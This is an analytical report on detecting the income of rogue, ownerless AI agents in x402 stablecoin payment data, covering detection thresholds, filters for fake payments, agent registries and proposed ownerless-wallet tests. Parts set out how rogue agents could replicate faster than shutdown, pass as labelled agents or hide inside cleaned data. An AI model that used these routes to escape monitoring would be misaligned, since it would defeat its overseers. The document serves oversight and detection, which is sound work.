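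The likelihood ratio puts a number on how little this reveals. Only the ratio matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains, and not how probable the evidence is under either hypothesis alone. If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, and rogue growth would shift the expected reading by d error widths, then a reading z widths above the forecast has a likelihood ratio of

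exp(z × d − d² ÷ 2).

A 20% error in forecasting next month's legitimate flow is an error of about 23 percentage points in its growth, so the shift of 0.05 points makes d about 0.002. Even if growth comes in at 61%, two error widths above the forecast, the likelihood ratio is only 1.004, because growth that high would be almost as likely without any rogue agents. An analyst who thought the threat 5% likely should now think it 5.02% likely.

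At the detection threshold, d is 2. If the total then equals the amount expected under rogue growth, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4, which raises a 5% probability of rogue growth to 28%. That is a good reason to investigate, but rogue growth would still be the less likely explanation.

A more sophisticated statistical test of the same monthly figure wouldn't do better than a cut-off on the excess. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes likelihood ratio tests as optimal by the classical measures of performance. When errors are normal, the cut-off is a likelihood ratio test, because the likelihood ratio always rises with the excess.

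These ratios assume a particular size of rogue flow. "Rogue agents are multiplying" combines many hypotheses, one for each possible size and growth rate, and each predicts a different total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statisticians known as likelihoodists consider such combinations too vague to have an objective likelihood. An analyst can still use the method but should state which rogue flow the calculation assumes.

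### What a narrower measure gains

The analyst doesn't have to use the whole total. A narrower measure would leave out most legitimate payments and keep as much rogue income as possible. Two fractions describe how well it does this. *Coverage*, c, is the share of rogue flow that the measure captures, and *leakage*, q, is the share of legitimate flow that it still lets in. The measure then adds up to

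qL + cR

and rogue income shows once cR exceeds k × e × qL. Compared with the total, this lowers the amount of rogue income needed by a factor of c ÷ q, so the signal appears earlier by

ln(c ÷ q) ÷ ln(b ÷ a) months.

Suppose the measure captures 60% of rogue income and lets in 2% of legitimate income. Then c ÷ q is 30, and in the worked case the gain is about 41 months, which cuts the wait from 53 months to about 12. At the end of the wait, rogue agents are earning close to $70,000 a month instead of $620 million.

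This assumes that the analyst can forecast the narrower series as accurately as the total, which may not be true, because a small, odd collection of payments can be harder to predict than a large, varied one. If its error is e2 instead of e, the gain shrinks by ln(e2 ÷ e) ÷ ln(b ÷ a) months. With an error of 50%, the gain shrinks by 11 months and the wait becomes 23 months. The gain would disappear only if the error reached 600%, which is 30 times that of the total.

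Chance variation also matters again if the measure counts few things. If it normally finds 25 suspicious wallets, chance alone would typically move that number by 5, or 20%, which is as large as the forecasting error in the example. Canonero and Cowan's formula combines the two into an error of about 28%.

Lower leakage is usually a better target than higher coverage. In the worked case, raising coverage from 60% to 100% would bring detection forward by about six months, while halving leakage from 2% to 1% would bring it forward by eight. Leakage could also, in principle, be halved repeatedly. It can therefore be worth missing a good deal of rogue income in order to exclude far more legitimate income.

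### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies the worked case one number at a time. The last column uses the narrower measure, with 60% coverage, 2% leakage and the same relative error as the total.

| Change | Wait using the total | Rogue flow by then, per month | Wait using the narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 months | $620 million | 12 months |
| Error of 5% | 36 months | $15 million | none |
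| Error of 50% | 64 months | $7.2 billion | 23 months |
| No legitimate growth | 20 months | $400,000 | 4 months |
| Legitimate growth of 20% | 107 months | $126 trillion | 24 months |
| Rogue growth of 15% | never | – | never |
| Rogue growth of 50% | 16 months | $4 million | 4 months |
| Rogue growth of 100% | 8 months | $1.2 million | 2 months |

The $126 trillion is many times what the world economy produces in a month, so with legitimate growth at 20%, analysts could never detect the rogue agents from the total in practice. The row with no legitimate growth is closer to what Bitquery found for 2026. If trade stayed flat and analysts could forecast it to within 20%, the total would still be somewhat useful.

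When rogue and legitimate income grow at the same rate, waiting doesn't help with either measure. A measure would work only if it separated the two incomes well enough from the start, which in this example requires c ÷ q to exceed 80.

### If legitimate trade were predictable

The argument depends on analysts being unable to forecast legitimate trade accurately, and this might change. Agent payments could become steadier as they spread to more buyers and sellers and each customer matters less. But in the table, cutting the forecast error from 20% to 5% shortens the wait by only 17 months. The error enters the formula through a logarithm, so even large improvements in forecasting have a limited effect on the wait.

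So far, even keeping the forecast error to 20% looks hard. Ling and colleagues report about 4 million x402 payments on Base in October 2025, 64 million in November, 43 million in December and 12 million in January. A forecast that each month would match the last would have been too low by a factor of 16 in November and too high by a factor of 3.5 in January. Much of the swing came from three wallets that began paying themselves on 13 November and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November. Dollar totals may swing less than these payment counts, but a forecast based on past growth would not have anticipated the self-payments.

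Longer forecasts are no more precise. The low end of the 2030 range in Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* is about a fifth of McKinsey's upper figure. Even if the firms counted the same things, a difference of only about 3.5 percentage points in their monthly growth rates would produce that gap over four years. To forecast legitimate trade to within 20% at month 53, an analyst would have to know its monthly growth rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

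Frequent updates would avoid that build-up, but a forecast based on last month's total already includes last month's rogue income, so it treats earlier rogue growth as normal. Canonero and Cowan describe the same difficulty in physics. If nothing else is known about the background, physicists can't use a count to show that a signal exists, because some level of background will fit any count. They therefore estimate the background by taking a control measurement, a count from a sample they believe contains no signal, and multiplying it by a known factor.

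Agents' card purchases are the nearest equivalent, because identity checks should keep most rogue agents from using cards. But nobody knows the ratio of card purchases to stablecoin payments, or whether it stays the same from month to month.

An analyst without a good control could assume the worst case. *Signal Significance in the Presence of Systematic and Statistical Uncertainties* does this for theoretical errors, which don't vary randomly as measurement errors do, by assuming that the background is as large as the theory allows. If 20% were a firm upper limit on the error in the worked case, rogue income would only have to exceed that limit, rather than a multiple of it, and the wait would fall to 44 months. But x402 trade is too erratic for anyone to guarantee such a limit.

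### If rogue agents multiply much faster

A rogue growth rate of 25% a month may be too low. Software copies itself quickly, and a rogue population with enough money could double in much less than a month. At 100% a month, rogue income would show up in total agent revenue after eight months, so faster growth makes the total more useful.

Faster growth shortens the time to detection with both measures, but it can't lower the threshold below its starting value. Rogue agents must earn at least k × e × L0, or $400,000 a month, before they can be detected in the total. That is 80 times what they earn at the start. The minimum for the narrower measure is about $13,000 a month, less than three times the starting amount, so it can detect a much smaller population however fast the agents multiply.

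Very fast income growth may also be hard to sustain. Copying a model takes only computing capacity, but each new copy has to find a paying customer or a victim to earn anything. If the copies compete for the same work, their income will grow more slowly than their number.

### If rogue income was never in the total

The total may never have been informative. The published x402 totals leave out token trading and ordinary stablecoin transfers, and they would also miss any income a rogue agent received through a human helper's bank account.

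This objection is largely right for the totals that exist today, and it strengthens the case against them, because the worked case assumed that the total included every dollar of rogue income. If the total included only a tenth of it, rogue income would take about 28 months longer to show, and if it included none, rogue income would never show.

A narrower measure can have the same problem. Narrowing the total to a subset of x402 payments removes legitimate trade, but it does not recover rogue income that the x402 records don't contain, and the measure's coverage has to allow for this. To find the missing income, an analyst needs other records, such as ordinary stablecoin transfers or what rogue agents spend.

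### What constant growth leaves out

Real growth comes in bursts. If rogue agents found a new source of income and earned an extra $1 million in one month, the total in the worked case could reveal them immediately. But legitimate trade has bursts too. Ling and colleagues trace the last large jump in their data, about 395,000 extra payments a day in June 2026, to a single pair of addresses. An analyst who saw only the total could not tell whether such a jump came from a customer, a test or a rogue agent.

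Growth also slows eventually. Suppose rogue income levelled off at $10 million a month. In the worked case, it would reach that amount after 34 months, when the threshold was already about $46 million, so the total would never reveal it. The narrower measure would have detected it nearly two years earlier.

The two growth rates may not be independent either. If rogue agents mostly sell to legitimate ones, their income will tend to rise and fall with legitimate trade. That would bring b closer to a and lengthen the wait.

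Finally, the formula uses data from one month at a time, though an analyst could combine several. If forecasting errors were independent from month to month, the best weighting of all the months so far would allow detection up to 11 months earlier in the worked case. But errors in forecasting growth tend to persist. An analyst who underestimates legitimate growth this month will probably do so next month too, and the accumulated revenue above the forecast will look much like income from a growing rogue population.

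## Remove manufactured payments and subtract identified agents

A narrower measure should exclude legitimate payments that an analyst can explain. The easiest to explain are those an operator makes between its own addresses. The analyst can then try to separate AI agents from ordinary scripts and subtract the agents whose owners are known. Each removal lowers leakage, the share of legitimate income that remains in the measure. But a removal helps only if it takes out a larger share of legitimate income than of rogue income, and some published filters could easily take out a larger share of rogue income.

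### Finding the payments

Ling and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to sort real x402 payments from manufactured ones. They covered USDC payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a transfer only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it, because other USDC transfers use the same type of signed authorisation as x402. This gave 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 paying addresses to 116,781 receiving ones. Without the facilitator rule, they would have counted only 3.6 million more payments, but the total value would have been $772 million.

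The rule misses payments through unlisted facilitators. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system in agent marketplaces, uses a wider rule that also accepts payments to known x402 sellers. Newer payment schemes will make counting even harder. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes one in which the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers in a single transaction. One blockchain entry could represent hundreds of purchases, which would make tests based on the number or price of payments less reliable.

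### Why older tests for fake trading fail

Manufactured payments cost their makers almost nothing because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million settlements cost about $356,000 in fees. Operators also have a reason to inflate the count, since public x402 indexes rank services by completed payments. Payments fell sharply when Coinbase's facilitator, the largest, began charging per settlement on 1 January 2026, though some of the biggest operators were winding down at about the same time.

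Researchers already had tests for wash trading, in which a trader buys from himself to make a market look busy. The tests look for signs such as a common source of funds, identical amounts and regular timing. They work on crypto exchanges because a manipulator's software behaves differently from a human trader. In agent payments, the honest buyer is software too, and Ling and colleagues give four reasons why most of the tests then fail:

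- **Automation.** Honest agents also pay often, at all hours and sometimes at regular intervals.
- **Amounts.** A service that charges a tenth of a cent per request produces huge numbers of identical tiny payments.
- **Funding.** Companies that hold wallets for their customers' agents top them all up from one account, just as an operator funds a fleet of fake buyers.
- **Market data.** Several tests need price quotes or an order book, and a plain transfer has neither.

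Investigators of money laundering have a similar problem. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on training models to find laundering wallets among stablecoin users on Ethereum, reports that legitimate trading bots often move funds as quickly and in as complicated a way as launderers. A rogue agent would probably have most of these traits too, so behaviour alone won't distinguish rogue agents, honest agents and fake buyers.

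### The value-closure test

One of the older tests still works, because it depends on where the money goes and not on how the buyer behaves. A real purchase moves money to someone the buyer doesn't control. If a seller sends its receipts back to the wallet that funded its buyers, the money has gone round in a circle, which ordinary commerce doesn't require. Ling and colleagues call this value closure and test for it in three steps:

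1. They map the x402 payments between addresses, along with the transfers that funded the buyers and the transfers that moved money out of the sellers' addresses.
2. They group addresses into clusters. Wallets belong together if the same funder supplied them and had little to do with anyone else, or if their addresses share a pattern of characters too unusual to be an accident. Exchanges don't count as a common funder, because otherwise all their customers would end up in one cluster.
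3. They check whether each payment stayed inside its cluster.

The result is three tiers:

| Tier | Rule | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address pays itself, or no money leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient share a cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

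Ling and colleagues call only the fictitious tier manufactured, and they apply that label strictly. One operator, lnpay, gave each of 337 wallets $40 or $50. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the original funder. Because the other 1.66% went elsewhere, Ling and colleagues classify these payments as internal rather than manufactured.

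An internal payment may still reflect real work. A company that hosts agents for its customers might record their work this way, much as a payment processor keeps an internal ledger. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intent. Because a common funder doesn't prove common control, they looked for a second sign of it in each cluster, such as money returning to the funder or most of the payers starting on the same day. The fictitious and internal tiers together make up 84.98% of payments. If every internal cluster without a second sign were independent, the share would fall to 72.38%.

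### How much independent trade is left

Ling and colleagues can only bound the amount of genuine demand, which is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper bound is everything outside the fictitious tier, and the lower bound is the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The blockchain doesn't contain the information needed to narrow the range.

To learn more about the unattributed tier, Ling and colleagues had seven people judge whether each of 500 payers looked like an independent customer, then trained models on the 438 cases with a clear verdict. The models classed 87.82% of the 457,400 payers in the tier as behaving like manufactured ones. The researchers treat this as a rough estimate because the judges may have marked down any payer that looked automated. A rogue agent's customers could fail such a test merely because they were software.

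Citing Artemis, the crypto research firm Four Pillars wrote in about January 2026 that artificial transactions had fallen from around 90% of the total to between 20% and 30%. It took this as a sign of real economic activity. That share is far below the 84.98% in Ling and colleagues' data, but the two figures may measure different things. Artemis's filter targets self-payments and circular flows, so it is closer to the fictitious tier alone (21% of payments) than to the fictitious and internal tiers combined. The periods also differ, since more than 80% of the payments in Ling and colleagues' data came before January.

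The filters' results are closer when measured in dollars. Ling and colleagues' fictitious tier contains 54% of the value, and Artemis's filter removed about 47% in the month that Levine examined. If the legitimate flow in the worked case had a similar mix, removing 54% of it would make detection about nine months earlier, provided the filter removed none of the rogue income. The remainder might also be easier to forecast, because it would no longer jump whenever an operator switched a fleet of self-paying wallets on or off.

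### Separating agents from scripts

A payment that reflects real demand may still come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. News coverage often ignores this. For example, *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) presents Chainalysis's raw count for Base as growth in payments made by AI agents.

Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. From the $52.7 million settled through known facilitators, Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely commerce, to which Hodge applied two tests:

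- The permissive test accepts any payer that could plausibly be an agent. A facilitator must have submitted the payments, which must average less than a dollar and vary in amount.
- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months. In addition, the payer must either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller.

The strict test accepts 0.6% of the money and the permissive test 7.5%. Averaged over about 16 months, these shares come to $10,000 and $120,000 a month. Hodge separately estimates that agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which is close to the lower figure.

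The test relies heavily on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge points out that many of today's agents may have a single purpose and pay one service repeatedly, and the test would mistake such agents for scripts. Conversely, a script that buys varying amounts of computing time would make payments of different sizes and could pass the permissive test.

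Websites can observe much more about a visitor than a blockchain records about a payer, but they also have trouble identifying agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that bots follow fixed scripts, while agents respond to what is on the page and pause while the model works. The most sophisticated detectors it tested, which sorted visitors only into humans and bots, misclassified roughly one in three agents as human. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a script can pose as an agent by using software made for agents.

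Distinguishing scripts from AI agents may not be worthwhile when looking for rogue income. A rogue agent that had to make the same payment every hour might well write a script to do it. A filter that removed scripted payments would remove these too, even though the money was the rogue agent's.

### How cleaning could delete a rogue group

Neither Ling and colleagues nor Hodge set out to find rogue agents, so we can only infer what their rules would do to a rogue group. A made-up example can illustrate this inference.

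Suppose a rogue agent uses one wallet to give $50 each to 20 copies of itself. The copies clean data for the same six customers at a fixed five cents a request. Together they earn $5,000 a month, which is the rogue income at the start of the worked case. They send most of it to a hub wallet in ten-cent x402 payments, and money from that wallet rents the computers they all run on.

| Payments | Under Ling and colleagues' rules | Under Hodge's rules |
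|---|---|---|
| Customers to copies | Unattributed | Removed, because each copy has only six buyers |
| Copies to hub | Internal | Kept as commerce, because the hub has 20 buyers, then classed as scripted because the price is fixed |

Ling and colleagues' rules keep the group's sales in the unattributed tier. But an analyst who discarded the whole cluster because the payments to the hub are internal would lose those sales too. Hodge's rules remove the sales at the first stage. They initially keep the payments to the hub, which only move money within the group, but neither the sales nor the payments remain after both stages.

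The group looks very much like lnpay, with one funder, many similar wallets and a hub. Its timing wouldn't distinguish it either, since a rogue group working day and night would look like the internal clusters. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue, but only 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for those in the fictitious tier.

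Hodge's three screens keep about 49% of the money. Assuming they keep the same share of legitimate income, they bring detection forward only if they keep more than 49% of rogue income. The permissive test keeps about 3.6% of the original money, so it could miss most rogue income and still be useful. In the example, however, it misses all rogue income, so coverage in the gain formula is zero and no reduction in leakage can help.

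### Keep the clusters and check what they earn

The remedy is to set suspicious clusters aside instead of deleting them, and then examine any that earn money from outside. This too is an inference, not a published method. For each cluster, an analyst would add up the money arriving from outside addresses, excluding the original funding but including ordinary stablecoin transfers, which customers might use instead of x402.

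Such a check would easily tell lnpay from the rogue group. The lnpay wallets took in $1,261,430 through x402, but Ling and colleagues traced only $314 of it to anyone outside the fleet, an amount the rogue group would earn from its customers in about two days. Most of lnpay's money also went back to its funder, whereas the rogue group's would go to whoever rented it the computers.

Three clusters contain 80% of the internal tier, so checking the largest clusters would cover most of the payments quickly. Small groups would take more work, because Ling and colleagues built their clusters around the hubs that receive the most payments. A group of 20 copies might be too small to appear among them, and would then remain in the unattributed tier alongside ordinary buyers and sellers.

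Outside income doesn't prove that a group is rogue. A company that hosts its customers' agents would also have one funder, many wallets and real sales. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to find out whether anyone is accountable for the wallets. Money from exchanges could come from a customer or from the operator itself, so an operator could fake demand by paying its own wallets through an exchange. This would add false alarms but wouldn't hide rogue income.

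### Labels that identify an agent's owner

Many of the remaining payments belong to authorised agents. If a reliable label showed whom an agent acted for, an analyst could subtract its income without judging its behaviour. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* describes emerging standards for how agents prove who they are and how payments are authorised and settled. These standards provide two kinds of label.

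Google's AP2 and the card networks' schemes identify the buyer. Under AP2, a user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. The card networks' schemes give agents credentials that let a shop recognise them.

ERC-8004 (also called EIP-8004), a proposed standard for public registries of agents, can identify the seller. Its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), registering an agent creates a token that represents its identity and can link to a file describing its services. The entry also names a wallet for receiving payments. This is initially the owner's address, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. A second registry holds customers' ratings. The standard also provides for a third, for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found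 none running by mid-May 2026.

Only a label on the recipient is useful for measuring income. If a sanctioned agent with a valid mandate unknowingly buys data from a rogue one, the label on the payment identifies only the buyer. An analyst who subtracted every labelled payment would therefore delete the income that the signpost is meant to detect.

### How much of the trade has a label

No published figure shows what share of agent payments has a label of either kind. Nearly all card payments should have one, at least in the sense that a bank knows who the cardholder is. For stablecoins, the available figures mostly cover registrations rather than payments.

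Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, 62% of them on BNB Smart Chain. Few seem to represent working agents. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May and found that only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. Nearly half the Ethereum identities came from bulk registrations, and 1% of the wallets there owned 58.5% of the identities.

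Even the number of registrations is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues found 50,985 on Base in May by reading the blockchain directly, but Jin and colleagues found only 40,591 there in August using a public summary of the registry. The different sources may explain the gap.

Linking an identity to a payment is harder than counting identities. Xiong and colleagues could do it reliably only when a payment went directly to a wallet that exactly one agent had declared at the time. Some agents share a wallet, and others receive their money through an escrow contract, which holds the buyer's payment until the work is done. On Base, 669 ratings cited an x402 payment as evidence, and 668 of those payments had gone into the same escrow contract, so the initial payment didn't show which agent would get the money.

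Xiong and colleagues could attribute at least one payment to some of the agents on Base. Those agents had received a median of 70 cents and a mean of $16.74. Even if all 50,985 identities had received the mean, their total income would be about $850,000 over roughly 100 days. x402 as a whole would have carried about $10 million in that time, at $3 million a month. Labelled income was therefore probably well under a tenth of the total, although this estimate leaves out shared wallets and escrow payments.

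A listing in Coinbase's catalogue is a looser label. Ling and colleagues counted $13.3 million, or 30% of the x402 money on Base, that went to addresses sellers had advertised in the catalogue. But nearly 99% of this money was in the fictitious or internal tiers, so subtracting it would mostly remove the same payments as the value-closure test.

### What labelling could gain

The argument for labels is that legitimate commerce could then grow without hiding rogue income. If 90% of legitimate income has a reliable label and no rogue income does, subtracting the labelled income reduces leakage to 10% and leaves coverage at 100%. In the worked case, this brings detection forward by ln(10) ÷ ln(1.25 ÷ 1.15), or about 28 months.

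| Legitimate income with a label | Wait | Rogue income by then, per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 months | $620 million |
| 30% | 48 months | $240 million |
| 50% | 44 months | $97 million |
| 90% | 25 months | $1.3 million |
| 95% | 17 months | $200,000 |
| 99% | none | $5,000 |

Each halving of the unlabelled share of trade gains about eight months, so labelling the first half gains no more than raising the labelled share from 90% to 95%. The gains would be smaller if the unlabelled agents were the most erratic.

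The argument is stronger if the labelled share keeps rising. Suppose unlabelled legitimate income stayed at $100,000 a month and all the growth came from labelled agents. Rogue income would become detectable after about nine months, when it reached $40,000. About 97% of legitimate income would have to be labelled by then. Legitimate trade could keep growing without raising the threshold, as long as every new agent had a label.

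### Why a label may not be enough

Nobody has to register an agent, and Hodge reports that most participants don't. Honest agents without a label stay in the remainder and make rogue income harder to detect. That loss of sensitivity is tolerable, but a rogue agent with a label is a bigger problem because the analyst would subtract its income.

Getting a label appears to be easy. Hodge notes that nobody verifies ownership claims in on-chain registries. The owner in an ERC-8004 registry is a blockchain address, which a rogue agent can create for itself. The identity token is also transferable. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. The holder may not run the agent either, since Jin and colleagues point out that one wallet may hold the identity while another is used for the agent's business.

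A few mislabelled rogue agents would do limited harm to detection. If a fifth of rogue income had a label, detection in the 90% case would be delayed by less than three months. But if rogue agents had labels as often as legitimate ones, subtracting identified agents would no longer help. Copies of the same model running the same software might all learn to register at about the same time, so coverage could fall suddenly.

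Good ratings wouldn't make a label more trustworthy. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one top rating, which costs about a quarter of a cent to submit, is enough to lift a typical agent on Base above 90 out of 100. About 94% of reviewers on Base had never made the type of payment that x402 uses. The researchers flagged 90.6% of Base reviewers as coordinated because their first money came from a shared source. That may be too many, since Ling and colleagues warn that a common funder doesn't prove common control. Even so, *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that uses such scores to decide whom to pay could put an unlimited amount of money at risk.

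Labels can also become outdated. If a company registers an agent and later loses control of it, the agent is rogue, but its registration still names the company. A label justifies subtracting an agent's income only if someone has checked the owner's identity and the owner can confirm that the agent is still under control. An ERC-8004 registration doesn't establish either by itself, so most registered agents should stay in the remainder until an analyst finds out who is responsible for them.

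## Measure the income of wallets with no accountable owner

Many wallets remain after an analyst excludes manufactured payments and agents with verified owners. Most probably belong to ordinary people and companies that never had a reason to identify themselves, but a few may have no accountable owner. If the analyst could find those few, their income would be a much narrower measure than total agent revenue.

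### Three meanings of "ownerless"

"Ownerless" can mean that a wallet has no legal owner, that nobody can identify its owner, or that no human controls it. A wallet can be ownerless in one sense but not the others.

Almost every agent probably has someone who is legally responsible for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that could pay for their own operation indefinitely. They point out that legal systems don't treat AI software as a party in its own right and usually hold its developers or operators liable. In 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case against a chatbot's developers go ahead. The law is less clear when nobody knows who the developer is, and payment records can't settle who is responsible. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that regulators can hold a company responsible for an agent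 it deploys, but that responsibility for agents from anonymous developers remains unresolved.

Public transaction records can't show whether a human controls a wallet. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed ten projects that present themselves as AI investment agents. Four had public wallet addresses, so anyone could inspect their transactions, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether the software had acted alone or a person had signed each transaction.

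Records can only help with identification. From here on, an *ownerless wallet* is one for which a stated set of tests finds no accountable person or organisation. The tests have to be stated because a different set would give a different list of wallets. A fraudster's wallet can be ownerless in this sense even though the fraudster controls it completely. If a company loses control of its agent, the agent's wallet isn't ownerless at first, because the company's name is still attached to it. The income of ownerless wallets therefore only approximates rogue income.

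*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group IC3, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency with AI, but leaves open which of these dangers are realistic. A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent, because the agent also needs a computer to run on. Qu and colleagues explain that an agent can cover all its costs and still depend on one hosting account, so shutting down the host disables the agent however much money it has. The agent escapes this dependence only if it can start new copies elsewhere faster than others shut them down. An ownerless wallet may therefore belong to an agent that a hosting company could stop if it knew about the agent.

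### Five tests, in order

No published work appears to have set out tests for ownerless wallets, so the following is a proposal. The early tests are cheap enough for software to run on every wallet, and the later ones need more investigation. A wallet passes if the analyst finds:

1. **No registered principal.** No registry, catalogue or public label names a person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose identity someone has checked.
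2. **No link to an identity-checked exchange account.** The wallet's first money didn't come from such an account, and the wallet has never sent money to one.
3. **No recurring top-ups from outside.** Nobody keeps refilling the wallet without buying anything.
4. **No withdrawals to human spending.** The money doesn't go on things that a person would want and an agent wouldn't.
5. **Continued activity after any known operator has gone.** This applies only to wallets that once had a named operator.

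Nearly every wallet passes the first test. Ling and colleagues found 811 receiving addresses on the blockchain Base in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services, but only 624 of them had ever received a payment. In all, 116,781 addresses had received x402 payments, so about 99.5% of recipients were not in the catalogue. Many of these unlisted recipients have ordinary owners. For example, one payment processor on Base charges fewer than 75 merchants a fee of 1% or slightly more, which goes to a wallet with no name attached. Bitquery calculated that the processor earned $59,295 in August 2026. Its merchants presumably know who runs it, but an analyst with only the ledger does not.

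The exchange test is more informative. Exchanges swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. US guidance from 2013, described by Allen and colleagues, classes exchangers as money transmitters but leaves out ordinary users, so identity checks tend to happen at exchanges and not at wallets. The analyst can't see an exchange's customer records, but investigators can ask the exchange about a linked account. For example, the three wallets on Base that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate. They would fail the test, even though Ling and colleagues don't name an owner.

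Anyone can send money to a wallet, but only the holder of its key can send money out. A transfer from the wallet to an exchange is therefore good evidence about the owner, while a transfer from an exchange to the wallet may only identify one of the owner's customers. A new wallet's first funding is a partial exception, because at that point usually only its creator knows the address. Incoming transfers can also be fake. When Bitquery looked for who had funded Base's largest facilitator, almost every apparent funder was a scammer who had sent counterfeit stablecoins from an address resembling a real one. Analysts need to check that the token is genuine and compare the whole address.

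They also need to limit how many transfers they follow, because almost any wallet will connect to an exchange after enough of them. Innocent people's wallets can still show no link to an exchange within that limit. Some people earn stablecoins and spend them without ever cashing out, and others avoid exchanges for privacy.

### Top-ups as a sign of a sponsor

An agent funded by its earnings gets its money from customers, while a sponsored agent spends a budget it was given and then needs more. wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* describes developers giving agents budgets, and data from Chainalysis suggest that the practice is common. According to BTC-ECHO, nearly 90% of active x402 wallets now receive more money within 30 days.

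*Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, an article on the Turkish news site Haberler, gives the exact figures. Of the wallets that first received money in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis counted only wallets that had made payments on at least two different days. This probably excludes many, since 72.64% of the paying wallets in Ling and colleagues' data were active on only one day. The 90% figure therefore describes the more persistent wallets, which may be a minority.

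Other Chainalysis figures also suggest that sponsors are involved. wallstreet:online reports that the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days at the end of 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis infers that people now create wallets for particular tasks. Crowdfund Insider had earlier published figures showing that x402 wallets on Base had received about 12 times as much money as typical wallets there, although they were less than half as old on average.

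Top-ups still don't prove that a wallet has a sponsor. Sales income is also new money, so a wallet funded by sales can easily receive funds again within 30 days. The hub of a rogue group might top up its own copies. Automatic top-ups can also continue after the person who arranged them has lost interest, and someone who pays for an agent may not be able to stop it.

To reduce these errors, the test could count a transfer as a top-up only if it buys nothing and comes from a wallet that is not a customer. The analyst would then test the sender too. If the sender also has no accountable owner, the top-up doesn't point to a sponsor, and the two wallets belong in the same group. Tracing top-ups could also settle many cases at once. On the Solana blockchain, Ling and colleagues found that a single funder had supplied the first money for 56.59% of 227,133 paying wallets. Identifying that funder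 might provide an accountable sponsor for more than 128,000 wallets.

Wallets that nobody tops up aren't necessarily ownerless, since many will simply have finished the job they were created for.

### Withdrawals and missing operators

Most owners of a profitable agent will eventually want to spend the profit, so a wallet that has earned money for months without any of it going to shops, rent or other personal expenses may have no human owner. But some people and companies leave their money untouched, and people who have lost their keys can't spend it. The address that sells to Base's busiest buyer took in about $92,000 over 52 days, and Bitquery recorded only six payments from it. It could belong to a business that hasn't yet collected its revenue.

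A rogue agent could also fail this test. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. Payments to these workers could look like an owner's withdrawals, so the analyst should find out who received the money before excluding the wallet.

The last test adds back some wallets that the first test excluded because a registry names a verified operator. That operator may later close down or announce that it has lost control of the agent. If the wallet stays active after that, someone or something else is using it. This is stronger evidence than the other tests provide, because the operator had been willing to give its name, so a wish for privacy is a less likely explanation.

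Some operators disappear. Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue that offered services for payment on Base. Only 474 still answered with a request for payment, and 105 didn't answer at all. An analyst could repeat this check every month and look for wallets that keep earning or spending after their host stops answering. Some cases would have an innocent explanation, such as a company changing its web address or selling the service, or a bot still running on a prepaid server.

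A wallet's long life alone is weak evidence that its payments are real commerce. In Ling and colleagues' fictitious tier, where payments are circular, the paying wallets were active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of services in the catalogue.

A wallet that is one day old has had no time to receive recurring top-ups or pay anyone's rent, so it passes those tests automatically. It would be better to treat new wallets as undecided for a fixed period, such as 90 days. This would delay the result, and in the worked case, where rogue income grows by 25% a month, that income would almost double in that time. Publishing the income that remains after each test, instead of only a final figure, would let readers see an early increase that the later tests haven't yet confirmed.

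### What counts as income

The measure adds up the money that ownerless wallets receive from everyone else:

ownerless income = genuine payments received − payments from other ownerless wallets − starting funds, refunds and currency swaps

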